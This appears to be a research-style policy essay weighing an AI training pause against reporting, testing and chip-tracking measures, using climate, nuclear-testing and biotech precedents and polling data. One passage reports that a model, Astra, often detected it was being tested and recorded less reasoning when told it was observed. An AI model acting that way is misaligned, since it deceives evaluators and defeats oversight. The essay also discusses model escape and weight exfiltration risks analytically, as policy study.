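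No court has ruled on a joint pause in AI training, so how one would treat it is uncertain. This uncertainty makes a company's offer to pause if others do so less credible, because its lawyers may block the pause even if the others agree. It also gives a company that does not want to slow down a respectable excuse. Formal government approval or a narrow exemption would remove that excuse and show which companies had meant their offers. The July letter *Pacing the Frontier*, signed by employees across the industry, made a broader request. According to Fortune, it stated that the world lacks the tools to pace the whole frontier deliberately and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them.

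### Whether small promises support a large one

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that a developer is committed, meaning that it would stop even if stopping caused it large losses. A committed developer keeps small promises 95% of the time. An opportunist keeps them 90% of the time, because they require little sacrifice and a good reputation is useful. Seeing one small promise kept raises the observer's estimate from 30% to only about 31%, and seeing three kept in a row raises it to 34%. If a promise requires so much sacrifice that an opportunist would keep it only 30% of the time, while a committed developer would still keep it 95% of the time, seeing it kept once raises the estimate from 30% to 58%.

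Breaking a small promise reveals more about a developer than keeping one. In the same example, a broken promise lowers the chance that the developer is committed from 30% to about 18%. The figures are invented, but they suggest that the shortfall in evaluators' access deserves more attention than the 14-day wait, even if Anthropic always waits the full 14 days.

An opportunist may take care to keep small promises. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post does not expect Amodei to fake a pause now, because that would throw away Anthropic's reputation for very little gain. He would expect it only in what he calls the endgame, less than a few months before superintelligence. If he is right, a good record will reassure people for years but prove unreliable in those last months, the only time they need to rely on it.

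Small promises can still help in ways unrelated to reputation. A company that has paused once knows which jobs to stop and how to keep its staff busy during a pause, so the next one is easier. Evaluators who have checked a dozen short pauses will know what a long one should look like. Employees who joined because the company kept its word may refuse to help it break a larger promise, and it would harm the company if enough of them left.

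The same doubts arise between countries. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, would pause American AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed because China was determined to race, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing. The American lead is only about half a year, so a three-month pause would use up half of it, and a government that merely wanted to look responsible would be unlikely to give up that much. But China could also conclude that American companies had stopped because they could not control their models, and then it would not learn whether the United States would stay stopped once they could.

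Anthropic has set itself a test of this kind by saying it would extend its delay if it was not satisfied with its security and alignment work by January. An extension would be better evidence than the first six weeks, because the company would be giving up more of its lead after seeing what its rivals had done during the delay. If it starts on schedule, outsiders will not know whether the work was good enough or the company was unwilling to give up more of its lead, unless its evaluators have seen the standard it set beforehand.

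## Choosing which measure comes first

A government that wants both a pause and the narrower measures has to decide where to begin. It could start with reporting, testing and disclosure and leave the pause for later. It could stop the largest training runs now and write the detailed rules during the pause. Or it could start both on a modest scale and tighten them together. The order matters because the first measure affects who will support the next one, how much it will cost and whether it is still possible.

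### Company policies as a first step

In autumn 2023, three people who took the dangers of AI very seriously argued for starting with a small step, responsible scaling policies. In such a policy, a company states which test results would make it stop building stronger models and which safeguards would let it continue. Anthropic had published the first one that September.

Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's scaling policy, considered such policies a better-designed pause. He argued that campaigners for a pause seldom said what would end it, whereas a scaling policy sets conditions for stopping and restarting. He expected companies to agree because people give up future gains more readily than present ones. He also thought each success would give the policies' supporters more influence, much as presidents who get one bill through Congress find the next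 one easier. He expected governments to then turn the policies into law. He thought governments dealt well with industries in which 80% of companies had accepted a standard and 20% were ignoring it, because the remedy was obvious.

Karnofsky (2023), in *We're Not Ready*, would have preferred the whole world to pause at once, including production of the chips most useful for large training runs. But he feared that campaigning for a full pause would produce a partial one. A law might stop large training runs while chips and training methods kept improving. Progress would then jump when the law lapsed, and people would conclude that the campaigners had raised a false alarm. He would probably have welcomed an American law against training beyond the state of the art, even with weak enforcement, because of the signal it would send to other countries. He would have opposed a pause by executive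 order that the next president was likely to cancel, though he held both views with little confidence.

Company policies appealed to Karnofsky because people who disagreed about the size of the danger could still agree that some conditions would justify stopping. He thought this agreement was the most valuable step, since governments and companies could revise the conditions later.

Hubinger worked at Anthropic, and Karnofsky disclosed that he was married to its president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025. These ties don't make their arguments wrong, but both men were recommending that the world begin with something Anthropic had already done.

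Christiano (2023), who also helped develop responsible scaling policies, did not regard voluntary policies as a substitute for regulation. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, he said he would have had significant reservations about them if he had thought they made regulation harder, but he expected them to help, because officials could see what companies already did and require it of everyone. He estimated that very good policies could cut the risk tenfold, though he explained in the comments that this assumed international regulation to back them up. One reader found the figure wild, and guessed that even a strong international treaty would lower the chance of catastrophe only from about 60% to 50%. They differed mainly about how much researchers could achieve during a pause. Christiano thought a long conditional pause would bring far more effort and caution to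 the problem, while the reader doubted that a few extra years would be enough.

Critics thought these policies would delay a halt. One of Christiano's commenters predicted that the public would take "responsible scaling" to mean that carrying on was as safe as possible, even though companies were taking huge risks because politicians had failed to coordinate. Christiano conceded that the name might be wrong. A supporter of the 2023 pause letter objected that a company deciding for itself when to stop and restart faces competitive pressure in both decisions. He wanted to require developers to prove to an outside body that further scaling was safe, with no presumption that they ever could.

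Karnofsky had anticipated part of this criticism, acknowledging that governments might treat company policies as sufficient, or copy them into law and go no further. But he thought that if voters wanted more than companies did, an industry standard would become the minimum. If voters did not, he thought a standard that included a conditional pause would still be much better than nothing.

### What happened to the policies

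Each side has been partly right. Legislators built on company practice, as Christiano expected. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. But the law does not require the framework to include a duty to stop training when safeguards fall short, and that duty is what made the companies' policies a step towards a pause.

The duty to publish is now law, but companies have weakened their own promises to pause. Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge to pause in February 2026. In 2025, OpenAI changed its framework to allow it to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk system without them, as Rodriguez (2026) notes in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*.

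Rodriguez also reports that when outsiders tested Astra, the model detected about half the time that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Hubinger, who had foreseen this kind of difficulty, wanted the policies to leave a deliberate gap where the safety tests for the most dangerous models should go, and to block further scaling until researchers understood models well enough to fill it. Nobody has shown that Astra is dangerous enough to require those missing tests, but its release shows how a company may act when tests are inconclusive and no outsider can stop it.

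It is much harder to say whether the policies delayed a halt, because no major government was close to ordering one in 2023. California provides a partial test. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely and forbidden them to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September and signed a weaker law, SB 53, exactly a year later. SB 53 came too late to have caused SB 1047's defeat, but anyone who now proposes a similar bill to SB 1047 will have to explain why SB 53 is not enough.

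Fist and colleagues make a newer argument for starting with the narrower measures, one that does not depend on companies' promises. They would define in advance the point at which automated AI research becomes severely dangerous, and have companies move resources away from the riskiest work only if they passed that point. They think this will be impossible unless the government prepares now. They also fear that if AI causes disruption and officials have no plan, public anger will lead to crude measures such as broad bans on new data centres. If they are right, preparing now would make it easier to carry out a well-designed halt and reduce the risk of a bad one.

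Amodei's September proposal has a similar order. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide for companies by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes it as three escalating steps that begin with embedded evaluators. Only the later steps, coordination within the industry and then between countries, would slow development.

### Why stricter climate policies came later

Climate researchers call this kind of progression policy sequencing. Legal Planet's *What stands in the way becomes the way* (2018) explains it as choosing policies today that gradually remove the barriers to stricter ones. Most economists consider a carbon price the cheapest way to reduce emissions, but voters and industries have resisted it, so governments have usually begun with subsidies and technical standards.

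*What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way* (Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues, 2017) identified four barriers to a strict policy: its cost, opposition from groups that profit from the status quo, weak institutions, and other countries' free riding. Germany's support for solar power helped make panels cheaper everywhere. California used its unusual right to set its own standards for car emissions, other states adopted them, and the federal government repeatedly raised its standards in response. *Policy sequencing toward decarbonization* (Meckling, Sterner and Wagner) similarly found that early policies in California and the European Union lowered the cost of clean technology and built up businesses that favoured decarbonisation.

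Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff (2022), in *Policy sequencing towards carbon pricing among the world's largest emitters*, observed that this account had become influential "without much evidence" beyond case studies. They examined the G20 economies and 18 other large emitters. Their working paper, *Policy Sequencing Towards Carbon Pricing*, reports that countries with a national carbon price adopted it after all or almost all of the seven other kinds of climate policy. Moving from those policies to a carbon price took 5 to 18 years on average. Countries that already had more policies also tended to set a higher price.

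This pattern is consistent with sequencing but doesn't prove it. Linsenmeier and colleagues point out that a government already intending to tax carbon may pass easier policies first to prepare for the tax. They also derived the order only from countries that eventually priced carbon, which leaves out any that stopped at subsidies. They had to exclude several early adopters, including Norway, Sweden and Finland, because records of their other policies were incomplete, and these are the countries most likely to have priced carbon before doing much else.

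The narrower AI measures could lower three of the four barriers. Better verification tools would make a pause less disruptive, reporting duties would help an agency build up staff and experience, and inspections would make free riding harder.

The remaining barrier is opposition from those who profit from the status quo, and it is less likely to weaken. Solar subsidies created companies that gained from stricter climate policy. Reporting rules create work for auditors and evaluators, but they are few compared with the developers and chip makers that a pause would hurt. Auditors also depend on continued AI development for their work. Pahle and colleagues describe a comparable problem in Germany, where renewable energy companies became significant opponents of replacing their subsidies with stricter carbon pricing. Meckling and colleagues warn of the same danger, which they call lock-in. Companies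 that profit from certifying frontier models might oppose a pause for similar reasons.

There is also less time to act on AI. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today would fit under MIRI's proposed cap in just over four years, which is shorter than the low end of the range for carbon pricing.

Peng, in *What About Emissions?*, used a computer model to estimate how delaying a carbon price affects the price needed later. If a government relies on subsidies for up to ten years before it prices carbon, the price it needs in 2050 is 11% higher than if it had priced carbon from the start. After twenty years of subsidies, it is as much as 40% higher. If the subsidies are also intermittent, it is 67% higher, and Peng expects that politicians would then accept more emissions instead. The lesson for AI is that preparatory measures need a date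 by which the stricter one follows. But a pause that comes after a dangerous model has been trained can't undo that training, while a late carbon price can still reduce emissions.

### Agreements that ask little

Early measures can also give a misleading impression of success. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that countries generally keep their regulatory treaties even with little enforcement, but argued that this is because the treaties often require little more than the countries would have done anyway. They measured a treaty's depth by how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. A deeper treaty gives its members more reason to cheat, so it needs stronger enforcement. Among one set of environmental agreements, the correlation between depth and enforcement was 0.74.

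If ten developers each planned a largest run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP, they could all comply with a cap of 10^27 without changing their plans. If governments lowered the cap to 10^26, each developer would have to give up its largest run. A developer that expected to earn $5 billion from that run, and had a 50% chance of a $500 million fine for it, would gain far more by cheating. Its compliance with the first cap would therefore not show whether it would comply with the second.

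Compliance with a reporting law is weak evidence that a developer would obey an order to stop if the law requires what the developer already does. Most leading developers had published safety frameworks before California's SB 53 required them to. A government would learn more by requiring a short halt on a date of its choosing.

Modest agreements sometimes lead to stricter ones. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 originally required countries to halve their use of the main chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and three years later its members agreed to phase them out. Companies had found substitutes, so the stricter rule cost less than people had expected. Climate treaties were less successful. The framework convention of 1992 only encouraged rich countries to stabilise their emissions, and when the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set numerical limits, the United States never ratified it and Canada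 later withdrew. Earlier cooperation was not enough when the next step remained expensive. Narrower AI measures that make a pause less burdensome, such as verification tools, are therefore better preparation than those that companies merely find easy to obey.

### Acting before the option is lost

The best argument for an early pause is that a later one may be impossible. Barnett lists 15 developments that could prevent governments from restraining AI even if they all agreed that they should, and grades how hard each would be to reverse.

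| Reversal | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Better algorithms; new methods, including more compute at the time of answering; building a catastrophically dangerous model; releasing one; releasing a model that can survive without human help |
| Difficult | Chips spreading beyond governments' knowledge; chip production spreading; training across many small sites; failed limits on research; public dependence on AI; geopolitical change |
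| Possible | Tampering with chip monitors; companies' political influence; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

Dangerous models are the most difficult case. Developers may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but only a few to run it. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Developers also make many copies during ordinary training, because they spread the model over many chips and save it at intervals.

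A developer that deleted a dangerous model would struggle to prove it. It might first have copied the model from its own secure hardware, which would be much easier for the developer than for a thief. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. He thinks that once a developer has created a catastrophically dangerous model, governments should monitor how that developer runs models and watch for anyone taking the weights.

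One argument is that governments should act early, without waiting for better evidence, because they would get no clear warning before losing the option to pause. Nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many, or can tell before a model is trained what it will be able to do.

Yet Barnett recommends first building what he describes as infrastructure for a later halt, rather than halting immediately. He would have governments locate existing chips, keep chip production concentrated in a few places, pay for monitoring technology, and require developers to report their models' capabilities, their incidents and their stocks of hardware. He adds protection for whistleblowers and, as a further option, resident inspectors like those at American nuclear plants. Someone who wants the narrower measures first could accept all of these proposals.

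Barnett's argument supports more than the list, however. Tracking chips can slow their spread, but reporting alone would not stop any of the five developments he considers almost impossible to reverse. A government might learn from a report that a company had just trained a model that nobody could verifiably delete. If the danger is as close as Barnett fears, the government also needs to have the power to stop a training run when reporting begins.

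Whether to delay a pause depends on how quickly the opportunity for one is disappearing. Suppose a pause that began today would have a 30% chance of working, and two years of preparation would raise this to 80%, provided a pause was still possible by then. Waiting is better if the chance of losing the opportunity is below about 39% a year, because 0.8 × 0.61² is roughly 0.3. If a pause today would have a 50% chance of working, the limit is about 21% a year. Nobody can estimate the annual risk with any confidence, so the calculation can't determine whether to wait, but it shows that even people who think the opportunity is disappearing might reasonably prepare first. It also assumes that a failed pause could not be tried again.

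Governments can measure chips better than any other part of the problem. ChinaTalk estimates that in November 2026 about a fifth of China's AI compute was in data centres abroad that Chinese companies used remotely. Remote access supplied the equivalent of 1.2 million H100s, about a third of the compute that China could use to train its most advanced models. America's new licensing rule is meant to reduce this access. But Barnett would rather have small buyers rent chips than own them, because rented chips stay in large data centres that inspectors can find. If the rule leads Chinese companies to smuggle more chips instead, it could slow China while making a later pause harder to verify.

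An early American slowdown might also set the United States back less than opponents of the idea expect, since Chinese developers would have less to copy. ChinaTalk suggests that if following American models gains Chinese developers about six months' progress, and American companies held new models back for an extra six months, the balance between the two countries might change little. In this example, American companies delay releases but keep developing models. It therefore supports a country acting before it has a treaty, but is weaker evidence of what would happen if American development stopped completely.

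### The nuclear test moratorium and its successors

In 1958 the nuclear powers stopped testing before they had a treaty or inspectors. The Soviet Union, having just finished a large series of tests, announced on 31 March that it would suspend testing. The United States and Britain completed their own tests over the following months. All three stopped when talks on a permanent ban opened in Geneva on 31 October, apart from two more Soviet tests in the first days of November.

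The moratorium depended on a verification system that did not exist. In August 1958, experts from both sides had agreed on a design for a worldwide network of monitoring stations. Within months, new American data suggested that small underground explosions were harder to distinguish from earthquakes than the experts had thought. Negotiators spent years arguing over how many suspicious events inspectors could visit. By early 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three.

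Meanwhile, commitment to the nuclear testing moratorium weakened. At the end of 1959, President Eisenhower said that the United States was free to resume testing, though it would give notice first. France, which had never joined the moratorium, tested its first bomb in February 1960. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, and the United States resumed underground tests within two weeks. Two months after resuming, the Soviet Union exploded the most powerful bomb ever tested. In 1962 the nuclear powers carried out 178 tests, more than in any other year.

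A narrower treaty soon followed, signed in Moscow on 5 August 1963. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, all of which other countries could detect from a distance. It allowed underground tests and so needed no inspectors. The failed moratorium probably helped, because it had kept officials and scientists working on the subject and because the tests that followed it spread radioactive fallout that alarmed the public.

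The partial ban then made a complete one less urgent. It largely ended fallout from American and Soviet tests, which was what most protesters had objected to. To win over military leaders and the Senate, President Kennedy promised a vigorous programme of underground tests. About two-thirds of the 1,030 or so American tests took place after 1963. The comprehensive treaty did not open for signature until September 1996, 33 years after the partial one.

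During those years, governments paid for better seismology because they wanted to know what their rivals were doing underground, and from 1976 an international group of experts spent two decades working out how to share the data. The negotiators of the 1990s could therefore build on a monitoring system that had been only an idea in 1958. The comprehensive treaty has still not entered into force, because 44 named countries must all ratify it. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Even so, only India, Pakistan and North Korea are known to have tested nuclear weapons in the 25 years after it opened for signature.

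The partial nuclear test ban probably did not prevent a complete one, since the two sides could not agree on inspections in 1963. But it removed much of the pressure to keep trying, and critics of company scaling policies feared the same effect in 2023. The testing moratorium failed before anyone had built the means to verify it.

AI differs from nuclear testing in ways that make both problems worse. A large nuclear explosion is easier to detect because it shakes the ground and can leave debris in the air, while a training run takes place in a building that looks like any other data centre. Nuclear powers that stopped testing kept their weapons and lost no customers, but an AI company that pauses could lose customers. Testing could stop again after 1962, whereas a dangerous model that spread during a failed pause might remain in circulation. A pause that halts training while research continues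 would also share a weakness with the nuclear moratorium. Weapon designers kept working during the moratorium, which helped the Soviet Union resume with such a large series of tests.

### Starting both together

Dean and Larsen's plan combines audited compute disclosures with the 15% cap to avoid having to choose. Companies would already have built and tested the disclosure system by the time legislators made it compulsory, so the law would be quicker to write and more workable. They name MIRI's Plan S and the AI Futures Project's Plan A as candidates for the stronger agreement that should follow within the year gained.

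Plan A would require much more than disclosure. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, chip factories, their customers and data centres would register with the government and accept inspections. Owners would need permission to resell chips. Data centres that train models would publish basic facts about their runs. Eventually the chips would contain software that let either the United States or China halt them at any time. The post compares the registration rules to those for addictive medicines such as Xanax, which remain cheap despite such rules.

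Starting both measures together would make each more useful. Companies would have to keep accurate accounts because a limit depended on them, and the limit would be meaningful because auditors could check whether companies kept to it. Christiano suggested something similar in 2023: governments would require better safeguards before anyone trained a model larger than existing ones. Some safeguards would take a long time to develop, so the rule would often cause a temporary pause without a law requiring one.

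But a year is very little time for the diplomacy that Dean and Larsen have in mind. Barnett cites the START arms treaties as evidence that bitter rivals can accept intrusive inspections, but the United States and the Soviet Union opened talks in 1982 and didn't sign the first treaty until 1991. If an AI agreement took even a third as long, the plan would need three one-year delays. Governments would have to begin negotiating before the limit took effect, or be ready to tighten it while they talked.

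### Recombinant DNA and gain-of-function research

Biologists once combined a research pause with the writing of rules, and succeeded within two years. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter about recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They asked researchers everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would insert DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause cancer. The same letter included a plan for ending the pause, in which they asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to set up an advisory committee and write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

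NIH set up the committee that October. In February 1975, about 150 people met at Asilomar, California, and agreed to replace most of the moratorium with graded precautions. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the lab, and researchers would continue to postpone the most dangerous ones. NIH issued its guidelines on 23 June 1976, 23 months after the letter, and began to relax them in the late 1970s as the feared accidents did not occur.

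The pause gave researchers a reason to agree on guidelines quickly, because they wanted to return to their experiments. They could accept the delay because they expected the guidelines to end it. Downs and his co-authors would probably call the moratorium shallow, since it covered few experiments and lasted only months, but it led to rules that governed a whole field.

The guidelines bound only researchers with NIH funding. Congress considered several bills to extend them to private companies but passed none, perhaps because the guidelines' apparent success made a law seem unnecessary. Demands for a halt continued. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT, and it let them resume only after passing its own ordinance in February 1977.

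Biologists had several advantages that AI developers lack. NIH paid for much of the research and could withdraw the money. Almost nobody was making a living from the technology. Genentech, one of the first companies to try, opened only two months before the guidelines appeared. Researchers also knew how to contain bacteria and could make the precautions stricter as the risk rose. Nobody can yet rank AI models by risk as reliably, so an AI conference like Asilomar might agree that riskier models need stricter precautions without knowing which ones to require.

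The American pause on gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous or easier to spread, went less smoothly. On 17 October 2014, after a series of accidents at federal laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for such work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. It asked an advisory board to help develop a policy but set no deadline for lifting the pause. The pause initially halted 21 projects, but NIH later exempted ten of them. NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, after 38 months, when the government adopted a system for reviewing proposals one by one.

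The new reviews covered only a handful of projects in their first five years, and critics still argued that too much dangerous work escaped them. In May 2025, President Trump ordered another pause in federal funding until the government wrote a stricter policy. The first pause had therefore led to narrower rules but had not settled the dispute, partly because the rules covered so little of the research.

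A funding pause would barely affect frontier AI companies, which pay for their own training. The exemptions are a closer parallel. Each one may have been reasonable, since some of the projects could help prepare for an epidemic, but together they let almost half the halted work resume before the government had finished the rules. AI developers would ask for exemptions too, for instance to train models that defend against cyberattacks. A government that pauses first and writes the rules later needs to decide at the start who may grant exemptions and on what grounds.

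## Whether support for one measure weakens support for the other

Pauses and narrower measures need the backing of the same voters and legislators. A campaign for a ban might make a reporting law easier to pass by making it look moderate. Sociologists call this a positive radical flank effect, after the part of a movement with the most extreme aims or methods. But the campaign might instead convince people that everyone who asks for restraint is an extremist. Reporting rules might increase support for a pause by getting voters used to government supervision and giving them alarming facts, or they might become a substitute for a pause.

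As of December 2026, no published experiment seems to have tested these predictions on AI. Researchers have tested similar ones on animal rights, climate policy and retirement saving.

### Whether radicals help moderates

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 people in total. Participants first read about a campaign group whose aims and methods the researchers varied, then about a moderate group described to everyone in the same words. In the climate experiment, the first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all use of fossil fuels within one year. Its members either held peaceful marches and teach-ins or damaged company property and threw stones at employees' cars.

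Average support for the moderate group rose from 69.3 to 73.2 points when the other group used destructive methods. In the animal rights experiment, it rose from 5.01 to 5.25 on a different scale. Both increases are small, at about 0.14 standard deviations. If half the public supported a proposal, an increase of that size would raise support to about 56%. Participants who had just read about stone-throwers saw the moderate group as less radical and identified with it more.

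Radical aims had no such effect. Demanding an end to fossil fuels within a year changed support for the moderate group by half a point, and the true effect probably lies between a fall of two points and a rise of three. But radical aims reduced support for the group that held them. In the animal rights experiment, a group that wanted to end all human use of animals scored 2.53 for support, compared with 4.46 for a group that wanted better conditions on farms.

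A ban on superintelligence is a radical aim that most of its supporters pursue peacefully. If the results carry over to AI, organisations that call for a ban will lose some support but will neither help nor seriously harm a group that wants reporting rules. That should somewhat reassure advocates of narrower measures who fear guilt by association. However, participants rated groups, not bills. They also read about both groups within minutes, and Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that this makes a favourable contrast more likely. The researchers also warn that opponents could reverse the effect by persuading the public that the two groups are one.

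Evidence from real protests is roughly consistent with the experiments. After the climate group Just Stop Oil blocked the M25 motorway around London, the share of British adults who said they supported the more moderate Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to support Friends of the Earth more, but the surveys also found signs of growing polarisation. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes experiments in which extreme protests lowered support for the protesters but increased concern about climate change and willingness to act on it.

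According to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, OpenAI's San Francisco offices went into lockdown after an activist, said to be a senior member of the group Stop AI, allegedly made a threat. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence. They have no good reason to reconsider, since destructive methods in the experiments produced a small gain for moderates and a much larger loss for the groups that used them.

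### Whether a small measure replaces a large one

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested whether companies can avoid strict laws by restraining themselves a little. In experiments, they described voluntary environmental programmes to voters, environmental activists and government officials. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part.

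*Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, a follow-up, distinguishes how far companies go in a voluntary commitment (its depth) from how many join (its breadth). The White House Accord is broad but shallow because six leading companies signed it, but it never requires them to stop training. If AI works like environmental policy, such an accord will weaken demand for a binding law more than the same promise from Anthropic alone would.

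Three behavioural scientists found a similar effect when the weaker measure was a government policy. In six experiments published in 2019, they asked people whether they would introduce a carbon tax. The weaker policy was enrolling households in a renewable electricity plan by default. In some experiments, they compared people who could choose only the tax with people who could choose the tax, the default, both or neither. In others, they asked everyone about both policies but varied the order. In two experiments, they also tested for the effect in pension policy, where the stronger measure was a higher social security tax and the weaker one was automatic enrolment in a savings plan.

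| People asked | Policy area | Support for the tax alone or first | Support with the default available or first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 201 | Climate | 70% | 55% |
| 800, tax described mildly | Climate | 72% | 63% |
| 800, tax described as painful | Climate | 46% | 38% |
| 802 | Climate | 45% | 26% |
| 1,208 | Climate | 61% | 43% |
| 1,208 | Pensions | 59% | 41% |
| 641 policy school graduates | Climate | 76% | 59% |
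| 641 policy school graduates | Pensions | 64% | 54% |
| 757 | Climate | 70% | 60% |

(Where a number of people appears twice, the researchers divided them between the two rows.)

Participants could support both policies, yet many dropped the tax once they could have the default. Chance could explain four of the nine falls in support, but the climate results together show an effect of 0.30 standard deviations, about twice the gain that moderates got from a radical flank. Support also fell among the policy school graduates, more than half of whom had held a job in which they influenced public policy.

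In the experiment with 802 people, some could choose the carbon tax together with automatic retirement saving, which is unrelated to the climate. Their support for the tax stayed at 44%, so the effect was not simply a reluctance to approve two policies at once. People who considered the carbon tax first still supported the green default as much as anyone else, at around 86% in the largest experiment.

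In the final experiment, two kinds of information removed the effect. Among people who considered the default first, support for the tax was 60% with no further information, 72% if they also learned that the default would do little about total emissions, and 73% if they learned that the government could use the revenue to lower other taxes. Neither kind of information significantly reduced support for the default.

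A legislator proposing an AI reporting law could apply both lessons. She could say that the law would not stop any training run, and explain that people would keep the models they already use during a pause. She could also present the law as the first stage of a pause, because counting chips helps prepare for one. Supporters of the carbon tax could not make that argument about the green default, which did nothing to prepare for a tax. Nobody knows whether this approach would work as well for AI. Few voters can have a settled view of how a pause would affect them, whereas they have some idea of what a tax costs them.

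Company action does not always weaken support for law. Two studies of practices such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs suggest that public support for making a change compulsory can increase when companies announce it, possibly because the announcement draws attention to a problem people had not thought needed a law. The laws in those studies would require what the companies had already promised, whereas Malhotra and his co-authors asked about stricter rules. Both results could therefore hold for AI. If every developer published its safety tests, voters might become more willing to make testing compulsory but less interested in a pause.

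### What people say when pollsters ask

In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% of Americans said AI was developing "too fast", while 27% chose "about right" and 8% "too slow" (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans chose "too fast".

Other polls give similar totals. A Fox News survey found that six in ten registered voters thought the use of AI was moving too quickly (*Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*). A 2023 poll for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, found that 72% of voters wanted to slow AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. The difference between 72% and 64% does not mean that opposition has fallen, because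 the questions differ. Fox asked about the use of AI, not its development, which may also explain why it found more concern among people over 65 than among those under 30, while the AP poll found the reverse.

People who think AI is developing too fast may want a pause, or they may want safety tests, protection for workers or more careful companies. A question about speed alone doesn't mention laws, costs or rival countries. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) covered some of these in a survey of 2,051 adults in mid-September. Most respondents wanted to slow AI down, but very few wanted to stop it completely. Most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. A person can sincerely want both slower AI development and an American lead, but would have to choose between these goals if a pause bound only American companies.

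Many people who want slower AI development also distrust the government that would have to slow it. In the Fox poll, 63% lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. Since 60% thought AI was moving too quickly, at least 23% of voters held both views. Some of them might prefer a simple halt because officials would be unlikely to get it wrong, and others might want no new federal powers.

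Answers about feelings are even weaker evidence of policy views, because a cautious person could support anything from a warning label to a ban. In spring 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 American adults, "Which of the following describes how you feel about advances in artificial intelligence (AI)?" Respondents could choose several answers, and the most common were "cautious" (54%) and "concerned" (47%).

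More people support AI rules in general than support any particular rule. About eight in ten people in the AP poll considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Wiblin cites a poll in which four in five Americans, including nearly 80% of Republicans, wanted the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slowed development. That question at least mentions a cost, but it does not specify which rules, so supporters of a pause and supporters of incident reports can both cite the result as evidence for their measure.

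No poll seems to have asked people to weigh a pause against reporting and testing duties. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closer, using a conjoint experiment in seven countries that asked people to compare packages of rules differing in several ways at once. On average, respondents preferred safety to innovation, government authority to private authority, and international rules to national ones. Brazilians slightly preferred to let technology companies regulate themselves. The experiment did not test whether offering a weak rule reduces support for a strong one.

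*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found that people who trusted the government more were more supportive of both softer and stronger AI regulation. This suggests that the two kinds of regulation appeal to some of the same people, but it does not show that those people would keep asking for the stronger kind once they had the softer one.

An AI version of the carbon tax experiment would cost little to run. Researchers could offer half the participants only a conditional pause and the other half a pause, a reporting law, both or neither. About 800 participants would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point fall in support for the pause. Researchers would need about 1,600 to detect a flank effect of 0.14 standard deviations. In a third version, they could tell participants what the reporting law would not achieve, to test whether this prevents support for the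 pause from falling, as it did with the carbon tax.

### Pressure from outside and persuasion inside

Advocates disagree about whether to seek public support. The AI safety movement has mostly worked behind the scenes, which Transformer calls the "inside game". PauseAI argues that this leaves out a necessary step. It says policymakers have already heard convincing arguments and detailed proposals, but no group of voters will reward them for acting. A member of the European Parliament told the group that she agreed with it but could do nothing without public support. PauseAI offers to build that support, so it has an interest in making this argument. Still, the politician's reason is believable, because few people in her position would take on a rich industry for voters who do not care.

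Those who prefer quiet persuasion worry that public anger makes companies work on appearances. Suppose a developer can spend $1 million on a polished safety report that satisfies half its critics, or $30 million on isolating its test systems, which nobody outside the company will notice. Angry critics make the report a better investment. The experiments by Malhotra and colleagues add to the worry, because a shallow measure can satisfy officials and activists as well as the general public. In 2023, Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research centre, told Vox that OpenAI's calls for regulation always came with a qualifier, such as a threshold that exempted everything it already sold.

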